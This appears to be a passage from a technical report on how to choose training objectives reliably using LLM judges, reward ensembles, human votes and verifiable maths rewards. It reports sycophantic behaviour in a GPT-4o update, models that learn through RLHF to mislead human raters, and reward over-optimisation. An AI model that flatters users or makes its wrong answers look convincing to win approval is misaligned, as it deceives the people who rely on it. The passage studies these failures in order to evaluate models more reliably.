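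More varied ensembles also worked better. When a single large reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the winner beat a summary from the starting model in 85.3% of comparisons. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and 90.0% when their pretraining differed. With the different-pretraining ensemble, using the worst score instead of the average gave 88.3%, and using a penalty based on the standard deviation gave 89.5%. With the smallest reward models, though, both of these rules did slightly better than the average. Together with the flipped-label results, this suggests that cautious rules are worth using when single judges make large, separate errors, but do slightly worse than averaging when the judges are fairly reliable.

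No rule removed the flaws that all members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The members extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so they agreed most confidently about answers unlike any in their training data. If an unusual loss produces such answers, agreement among the judges therefore does not show that their scores are right.

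A panel of prompted judges can also cost less than one judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. The paper measured their agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On three question sets, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the human ranking in Chatbot Arena, and the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run as GPT-4.

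Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first question set from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76. Shared preferences in style also have less influence when judges match an answer to a reference than when they grade open-ended writing, so the result is weaker evidence for panels in a search like DiscoPOP.

Training several reward models takes more compute than prompting several judges. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by attaching three scoring heads to one shared reward model, which performed about as well as three full models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found a gain from separate pretraining, so heads that share most of a network probably also share more of their errors.

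### How often judges make the same mistake

The value of a panel depends on r, so several teams have measured how strongly the errors of different language models are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company.

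Such overlap distorts grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same favouritism when judges graded free-form answers without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what would be expected by chance given their accuracies. Across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B,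 for example, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

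The most direct measurements of whole panels date from 2026. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Five of them would have been worth about 2.0. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation on this task to 0.46. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the nine were worth 2.0.

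Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. On the 319 sentence items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. On RewardBench, the panel's majority vote was right in 92.7% of cases and the best single judge in 95.5%, although a team needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by estimated error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Weighting them by the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

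Larger panels are also worth far fewer independent votes than they have judges. Li and colleagues ran 32 judges on items from the same three datasets that Kohli used and found that the judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes by a similar measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent votes in the main test and 2.9 on a dataset of safety comparisons. Treating the ten judges' votes as independent made differences between answers look more certain than they were.

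Choosing judges that differ from one another helps more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, which largely duplicated one another, and replaced at most two members. By their measure, this made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more varied, and it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate of the 32, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

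These studies measure errors on single items, whereas a search compares averages over many answers. Averaging 160 grades cancels much of a judge's random error but leaves errors that recur across answers, such as those caused by a preference for length. Two judges' final scores for a training objective may therefore be more correlated than their verdicts on single answers, and a panel may help even less than these figures suggest.

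### Keeping one judge out of the search

Adding a sixth judge with r = 0.5 to a five-judge panel raises the panel's value from 1.67 independent judges to 1.71. The sixth judge is more useful if it takes no part in the search and grades only the finalists. For the seven DiscoPOP finalists and DPO, this would take 1,280 grades, compared with 16,000 for the whole search. The MT-Bench answers already exist, so no further training would be needed.

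The main comparison is between the winner's lead over the old objective under the search's judges and its lead under the unseen judge. The order of the finalists matters less, since near-ties will change places by chance. A lead that disappears was probably due to noise or to a quirk of the judges that selected the winner. Those explanations become less likely if the lead survives, but a lucky training run or a bias shared by all the judges could still account for it. Like any held-out evaluation, the check works only once. If the researchers switch to the objective that the unseen judge scores highest, they need another judge to check the new choice.

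The check can reveal less when the judges have more in common. In an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, a large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and scored it 2.21 points higher than an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points by the scores of reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 by the scores of those with different pretraining. The closely related models therefore exposed less than half as much inflation as the others did. Even 1.68 may be too high, because all the models had trained on the same preference data.

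Eisenstein and colleagues then scored the results of their reinforcement learning runs with two graders. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The other was PaLM-2, a general model from Google that had not been trained on those data and that they prompted as a judge. With PaLM-2, they found more cases in which the trained model had moved further from its starting point and got worse.

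Adding a judge from another developer tests whether the first judge favours its own model family. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated accuracy most for models from their own company. In Verga and colleagues' study, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth. If a loss scored well with GPT-4 because it made Gemma write like GPT-4, a judge unrelated to GPT-4 should give it a lower score.

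The same judge gives only a weak test of biases that models from different companies share, such as a preference for length. Developers train on much the same web text, and some also train on the output of other companies' models. In the 71-model comparison, belonging to the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

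A team can measure how much judges' errors overlap, rather than infer it from who developed them, by giving the search's judge and several possible unseen judges the same items with known answers and calculating how strongly their errors correlate. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items. The items should test for the suspected bias, for example with pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Of the judges accurate enough for the task, the best choice is the one whose errors correlate least with those of the search's judge. It need not be the strongest model available, as the replacements in Li and colleagues' panels show, but a judge much weaker than the models it grades will mark down correct answers that it fails to recognise.

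People make correlated errors too, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased in people's favour, because the same annotators' majority vote defined the correct answer.

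## Human ratings: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

If ten people's labels carry more independent information than nine models' verdicts, letting people choose among the candidates is a natural option. Companies already choose between versions of their models this way, and there are two well-documented cases from spring 2025. The first, which is mostly about luck, took place on Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. A few companies tested many unreleased models there and published only some of them. The second case is about bias. OpenAI relied partly on its users' approval when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people.

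### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. If model A's rating is D points above model B's, A's expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 14 points means 52% of the votes, 35 points means 55% and 100 points means 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. To find out who was testing unreleased models under code names, they collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers linked 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward. A company could watch the votes on all its variants and then release the one that did best. The site didn't publish scores for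 the others.

This is another case of the winner's curse, with the noise coming from voters. To measure it, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that Cohere competes on the same leaderboard.

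The paper also simulates longer searches, but its reported gains are inconsistent. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing only 10.

The site's operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this, replying that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. They also said that the gap between the two identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because the error margins overlapped. By their own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would inflate the best score by about 11 points, and the excess would shrink as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had simply chosen. The paper's current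 text describes simulated votes and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the researchers may have revised the simulation after the objection.

### How much of the gain is luck

The noise in a rating can be estimated from the number of votes. Near an even split, one percentage point of vote share corresponds to about 7 rating points. After n votes, the standard error of a share is 50/√n percentage points, so the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points. That is 7.8 points after 2,000 votes, the number Arena then required before announcing a score. The expected maximum of 27 normal draws is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer among 27 identical models would be rated about 16 points too high on average. For 50 models with 3,000 votes each, the same method gives 14 points, not far from Arena's 11.

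Noise alone therefore cannot produce a gain of 50 points at these vote counts. With 20 variants, such a gain requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. By Hu and Tang's formula, about nine-tenths of the winner's lead would then be real. This supports an argument in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixes up two effects and that a benchmark is meant to find better variants.

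Still, the reply does not answer part of the complaint. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first public response skipped over the cherry-picking. A company that can try dozens of models and hide the failures has an incentive to build models for the leaderboard. The "real" differences in the calculation are also differences in how much voters like the answers, which may not be what a developer wants to select for. For example, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

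Votes collected after a model's release can correct for the luck in its score. In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The policy it published in September 2025, under the name LMArena, is looser. A score stays preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, and every company may test several variants. Arena's April 2026 policy keeps both provisions. How much of the luck is removed depends on whether the old votes still count. If a rating pools 2,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 new ones, half of the lucky excess remains, whereas a rating based only on the new votes has none.

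Private testing also gives a company the voters' prompts, which it can use as training data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model grades ArenaHard, so this does not prove that human voters would have liked the model better.

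### What OpenAI's tests found before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training and the tests in more detail.

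For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Selecting parts of a training recipe one at a time carries the same risk, because it never tests the combination.

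Before release, OpenAI tested the update in several ways. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Safety evaluations, the only ones that could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model informally, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

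No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related behaviour, such as emotional reliance on the model, but did not use that research in the launch decision. It weighed the experts' unease against the good test results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model and then used it again to help decide whether to release it. If flattery raises approval, it raises the model's scores in both training and the test. A larger test, even one of all 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong answer. The experts' impressions were the weakest evidence statistically, but the experts were judging something other than whether they liked the answers.

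These are OpenAI's accounts of its own mistake, and they include no figures from the A/B test. Outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version, or whether they would still have preferred it after a month.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than quick reactions and to list known limitations when it announced an update.

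### Why raters reward agreement

Two years before the GPT-4o update, researchers had found that human raters can favour sycophantic answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a public set of human preferences about helpfulness, collected by Anthropic. The researchers labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

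Several ordinary reasons could explain this. On a public site, the person who votes is usually the person who asked, and people tend to find their own opinions sensible. An answer that agrees with the rater is also often correct, so a rater who has no time to check can reasonably use agreement as a guide. Finally, accepting a correction takes more effort than enjoying a compliment.

Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that pressure to agree varies with the topic,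 how open the user is, and the instructions given to raters. It also cites two studies by Cheng and co-authors. One found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, and the other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships.

Even a small average effect can matter in a search, because it can determine which of several equally accurate candidates wins, as a judge's preference for length can.

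### Higher approval without better answers

Raters also miss errors, which gives a model a second way to gain approval. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are correct, p the chance that a rater approves of a correct answer and q the chance that a rater approves of a wrong one. Then

approval = a · p + (1 − a) · q.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly (a), and raters approve of 90% of its correct answers (p) and 40% of its wrong ones (q). Its overall approval is 70%. One objective raises accuracy to 65%, which lifts approval to 72.5%. Another leaves accuracy at 60% but makes wrong answers more convincing, which raises q to 60% and approval to 78%, so a search guided by approval picks the second objective.

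*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Wen and co-authors, gave an early warning that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead people. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for this finding, along with work by Hosking and co-authors which found that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. Models can learn to mislead without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raters approve of, and a wrong answer that looks right on a quick reading is rewarded as much as a right one.

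Raters can lower q by checking facts, but checking takes time. So the problem is worst on long or technical answers, where a developer most wants a human opinion.

### Ten training recipes, rated by people

*RSI Arena* uses human votes to evaluate the work of automated researchers. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, had six days and up to 1,000 GPU-hours to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. They chose their own data and training methods, and six used preference optimization. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the resulting models blind. Each agent ran only once, so a high rating could be due to a lucky run rather than a good recipe.

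The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Huang and colleagues corrected for this much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, list items and bold text. Before the correction, NVIDIA's own assistant version of the base model led with 1,182 points, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra had 1,161. After it, NVIDIA's version had 1,094 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra had 1,095.

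Such a correction can go too far, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete. It also adjusts only for the features in its formula, which has no term for flattery.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes and answers from its own model's 213 to 276 contests, and three more days to train. In a new round of voting, eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant in the style-corrected ratings. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained most, going from 207 points behind to 35. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508. The earlier answers had often been too short to be useful, so some of the gain was probably a real improvement. One agent's model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, although another agent had concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever".

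Gains in votes had no clear relation to gains on 12 capability benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19), but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose by 68 points in the human ratings while its benchmark progress fell by 18 points, mostly because its answers stopped following the required format. It became more honest on a test that pressures models to lie, but its score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with dangerous requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and voters who ask everyday questions have little chance to notice such a change.

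Human and machine preferences agreed closely in the first stage. WildBench, a set of chat prompts graded by a language model, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings before the style correction. This supports using a judge as a stand-in for voters, but voters may not expose the judge's biases, because both may be responding to length. The median length of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.78 with its human rating.

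### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose people compare a finalist with DPO, and the finalist's true share of the votes is 0.5 + δ. After n votes, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead with a two-sided test at the 5% level, δ must equal about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. So δ = 1.4/√n, which gives

n = 1.96 / δ².

| True win rate | Rating lead | Votes for one finalist | Votes for 100 candidates |
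|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 78,000 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 490,000 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 1,960,000 |

The lower rows are the relevant ones for a search over losses. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, DiscoPOP would win about 52% of direct comparisons with DPO, based on their length-controlled AlpacaEval results against the starting model. Confirming that lead would take 4,900 votes, more than Zheng and colleagues collected for their whole study of MT-Bench.

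These are minimum figures because they count only usable votes that name a winner. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, visitors cast 1,685 ordinary votes, of which 1,291 passed the quality checks and 1,003 also named a winner. At that rate, the team needs about 1,310 comparisons to get 780 such votes, which takes about 110 hours at five minutes each. The team also needs more votes because votes from the same person are correlated. If every rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.05, the team needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many votes.

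Searching through many candidates also produces false alarms. If 100 candidates are all exactly as good as DPO, two or three of them will appear better by chance in a test at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 100 prevents this, but detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,870 votes per candidate instead of 780, or 187,000 in all. Human votes are therefore practical only for comparing a few finalists, and the shortlist has to come from signals that are easier to collect.

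Large differences take far fewer votes to detect. After the second stage of *RSI Arena* left the top places unsettled, the researchers ran an extra round. NVIDIA's assistant beat the Astra-trained model in 39 contests and lost in 18. If the two models were equal, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. However, this count isn't corrected for style, and the two models remained level after the correction.

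### A comparison of finalists

In a sound comparison, before anyone votes, the team writes down which finalists take part, how many votes each one gets and what lead counts as a win. If the team checks the tally every day and stops when its favourite is ahead, a chance lead is more likely to count as a win. Each objective also needs several models trained with different seeds, and the votes should be spread across them.

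The prompts should be new, not taken from the search, the preference data or a site whose prompts the team has already collected. Some should contain a mistaken belief or a bad plan, so that agreeing with the user and helping the user lead to different answers. It helps if the rater did not write the prompt, because an outsider has less reason to enjoy the flattery. Single exchanges are not enough. OpenAI blamed its failure partly on ignoring how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and only 86 of the accepted contests in the first stage of *RSI Arena* had follow-up questions. A team could have some raters use each finalist for several weeks.

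To blind voters, the software should hide the models' names, randomise which answer appears on the left, and show both answers in the same layout. It should also discard conversations in which a model reveals its maker, since Singh and colleagues identified dozens of anonymous models by asking them. Attention checks catch careless voters. In *RSI Arena*, some contests included an off-topic answer as a check, and voters passed 100 of 102 such checks. This shows that they were reading the answers, though they might still miss a plausible error.

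Raters need time and sources to find those errors. They should mark each answer as correct, wrong or impossible to verify before saying which one they prefer, so that the team can see whether a finalist gained approval by being right more often. Medical, legal or programming answers need raters who know the field. Experts cost more per vote, so it makes sense to reserve them for prompts on which ordinary raters disagree or cannot check the facts, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that ordinary raters missed.

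Finally, the votes the team uses to pick a winner can't also give an unbiased estimate of its lead over DPO. The team needs another round of voting for that, with new prompts and preferably new raters.

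## Tasks with checkable answers: the POISE search for reinforcement learning algorithms

Voters and judges can prefer a long or flattering answer to a correct one. Maths problems with known answers avoid this, because a program can check the model's final answer. In March 2026, Xia, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University used maths tests to choose among training algorithms. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* describes their search, called POISE, which tested 63 variants of an existing algorithm. The best variant raised a combined maths score from 47.8 to 52.5.

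### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward is a score from a check with a definite result. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the usual form, in which an answer gets 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. For maths, the check compares the answer with a known solution, and for programming, it runs a set of tests. Developers who train on such rewards don't need a reward model.

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage

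A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict rewards. GRPO does without one, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, because the other answers in the group provide the comparison.

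Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is correct. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1, so GRPO already gives more weight to rare successes. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### The search loop

POISE starts from GRPO and keeps an archive of every algorithm it has tried, with the code, training curves, test scores and a written explanation of the result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro does all the reasoning. In each round, POISE picks three earlier algorithms as parents, based on their scores, how much they differ from other entries, and a statistical estimate of how good their descendants might be. Gemini drafts several changes to a parent and picks the most promising. It then writes the code, checks it against the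 proposal and corrects any faults it finds. After training and testing, Gemini adds a diagnosis to the archive, which it can use in later proposals.

Each candidate trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,000 problems from a public collection called MATH. All candidates used the same main settings. This training is the part of the search that takes the most compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that checking a maths answer takes little compute, but measuring the quality of a proposed training method takes a whole training run. The paper's method therefore scores most proposals with a model that predicts their gains, and runs only selected experiments to keep the predictions accurate.

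POISE scored every trained model on six maths tests. Three of them, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, are small sets of competition problems. The model made 32 attempts at each of these problems and got credit if at least one was correct, a measure called pass@32. It made one attempt at each problem in the three larger tests, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The combined score, "Overall", gives each AIME set a weight of 0.2 and each other test 0.15.

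### What the best variant changed

The winner, VM-AV-GRPO, combines two main ideas. The first, analytic-variance scaling, came from its parent, AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9. Xia and colleagues describe it as a new way to scale advantages so that rare successes have more influence. The formula they print is

σ = √(mean of r² − μ²).

This is the ordinary standard deviation in another form, and GRPO already divides by it. The formula differs from GRPO's only in setting a minimum value for σ. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, σ is either zero or at least 0.33, so a minimum below 0.33 would change nothing. AV-GRPO's parent had divided by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems, and AV-GRPO mostly undid that change.

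If the code follows the printed formula, AV-GRPO's lead of 3.1 points over GRPO must come from something else. AV-GRPO also penalised badly formatted answers more heavily and reduced a bonus for varied output. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole set of changes. It could also be due to luck.

The second idea, validity masking, does change the calculation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong but well-formatted one 0 and a badly formatted one −1. In a group with five wrong answers and three badly formatted ones, the mean is −0.375, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and training makes it more likely. VM-AV-GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the well-formatted answers alone, as if there were a few extra ones, and gives the badly formatted answers a fixed penalty. With one extra success and one extra failure, the five wrong answers get −0.41 each,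 so training makes them less likely even though the group contains no correct answer.

VM-AV-GRPO also reduces the penalty on long wrong answers and adjusts how strongly it encourages variety during training. Because all these changes were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown.

### Where the 4.6 points came from

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives the sizes of the AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench sets. POISE's percentages are consistent with those sizes, so they can be converted to numbers of problems.

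| Test | Problems | Solved after GRPO | Solved after VM-AV-GRPO | Effect on Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 15 | 16 | +0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 8 | 13 | +3.33 |
| AMC | 83 | 70 | 73 | +0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 362 | 368 | +0.18 |
| Minerva | 272 | 67 | 66 | −0.06 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 239 | 238 | −0.02 |

The winning algorithm solved five more problems than GRPO on AIME 2025, which accounts for about 72% of the gain. Across the three small sets, including AIME 2025, it solved nine more, which accounts for 98%. Across the three larger sets, which total 1,447 problems, it solved only four more.

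This follows from the weights, under which one AIME problem counts for 0.67 points of Overall, as much as 22 MATH-500 problems. A variant called MSA-GRPO solved as many AIME 2025 problems as the winner and came third of the 64 algorithms, even though it solved 15 fewer MATH-500 problems than GRPO. Xia and colleagues chose the weights to favour harder tests, which is reasonable, but they also make the score depend heavily on the tests with the fewest problems.

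POISE used the Overall score to steer the search and pick the winner, and Xia and colleagues report the same score as the result. The reported results are therefore selection scores, although the paper calls them "held-out" and the test problems were separate from the training set.

### How much of the gain could be luck

Pass@32 is sensitive to chance on problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so whether it gets credit is close to a coin toss.

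Suppose that all 64 algorithms train equally good models, and that each model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems in each AIME set. The number solved in each set then has a standard deviation of 1.6 problems, which gives Overall a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The best of 64 would beat the average by about 3.5 points through luck alone. If GRPO's own run was also slightly unlucky, luck would account for the whole 4.6-point gap. This estimate may be too high, because ten is a guess and some of the 64 were clearly worse than GRPO, which leaves fewer real competitors. However, it also leaves out chance in the training run and in the other four tests, which would increase the role of luck.

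The full results show signs of this noise. DSV-GRPO solved four more problems than GRPO on AIME 2025 and four fewer on AIME 2024, although the two sets come from successive years of the same competition. Xia and colleagues also compared pairs of parents selected in the same round. In 26 of 50 pairs, the higher-scoring parent's best descendant was not better than the other parent's. They take this as support for keeping weak parents with potential, but it is also what one would expect if the differences between the parents' scores were mostly noise.

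However, something that AV-GRPO and its direct descendant share may well help. They have the two highest scores, and they were trained in separate runs. If the 64 scores had been assigned at random across the family tree, the top two would be parent and child only about 3% of the time. The actual chance of a coincidence is somewhat higher, because high-scoring algorithms tend to get more descendants.

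To measure how unstable these tests are, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on AIME 2024 and a 40-problem version of AMC. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. When they retested several small models trained with reinforcement learning, most of the published gains over the starting model were within the normal variation between runs. Gains on Qwen's maths base models, the kind POISE used, were stronger. GRPO training itself therefore quite likely helps, but it is less clear that one variant beats another.

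Averaging many attempts makes these scores steadier. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the standard error on AIME 2024 falls from 1.8 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.7 with 64. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) considers five attempts too few because two five-attempt averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025. *CircuitLens* (2026) leaves AIME 2025 and AMC out of its main analysis because they are so small.

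POISE already generates 32 attempts per problem, so it could have recorded the share that were correct without generating any more. Pass@32 is still worth reporting alongside that average because, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) points out, it can reveal when a model's attempts have become less varied. For example, SA-GRPO scored 73.2% on MATH-500, slightly better than GRPO. But its pass@32 on AMC was 54.2%, compared with GRPO's 84.3%, probably because its 32 attempts had become too similar.

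Xia and colleagues report one score per algorithm, from a single training run on one base model, even though *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that even random rewards can raise the maths scores of Qwen models. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the resources needed for training limited their follow-up experiments, that their evidence comes mainly from maths and a narrow range of models, and that their explanations of why variants work are hypotheses. Training GRPO and the winning algorithm five times each would have added ten runs to the 64 in the search. Scoring those models on a newer competition that POISE had never used would have given a held-out estimate of the gain.

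Replacing the judge with an answer key removed an important source of error. Gemini wrote the algorithms but did not score them, and no algorithm could gain points by making the trained model sound confident or write like Gemini. But Gemini still explained the scores, and its explanations shaped later proposals. Like GPT-4 in the DiscoPOP search, it could credit an algorithm's design for a good score that was due to chance.

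### Searching where the true reward is known

The simulated movement tasks in Alfano and colleagues (2024) also need no judge. The researchers searched for preference objectives with a four-legged "ant" that had already learned to run and now had to run without using one leg. The original ant scored 1,700 on this new task, while an ant trained specifically for it scored 3,900. The search used 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, each labelled to show which run was better, and in some versions the researchers flipped a share of the labels.

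They searched a family of objectives called Mirror Preference Optimization. With P and R as the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, as before, one version maximises the average of

g(β · [h(P(w)) − h(R(w)) − h(P(l)) + h(R(l))]),

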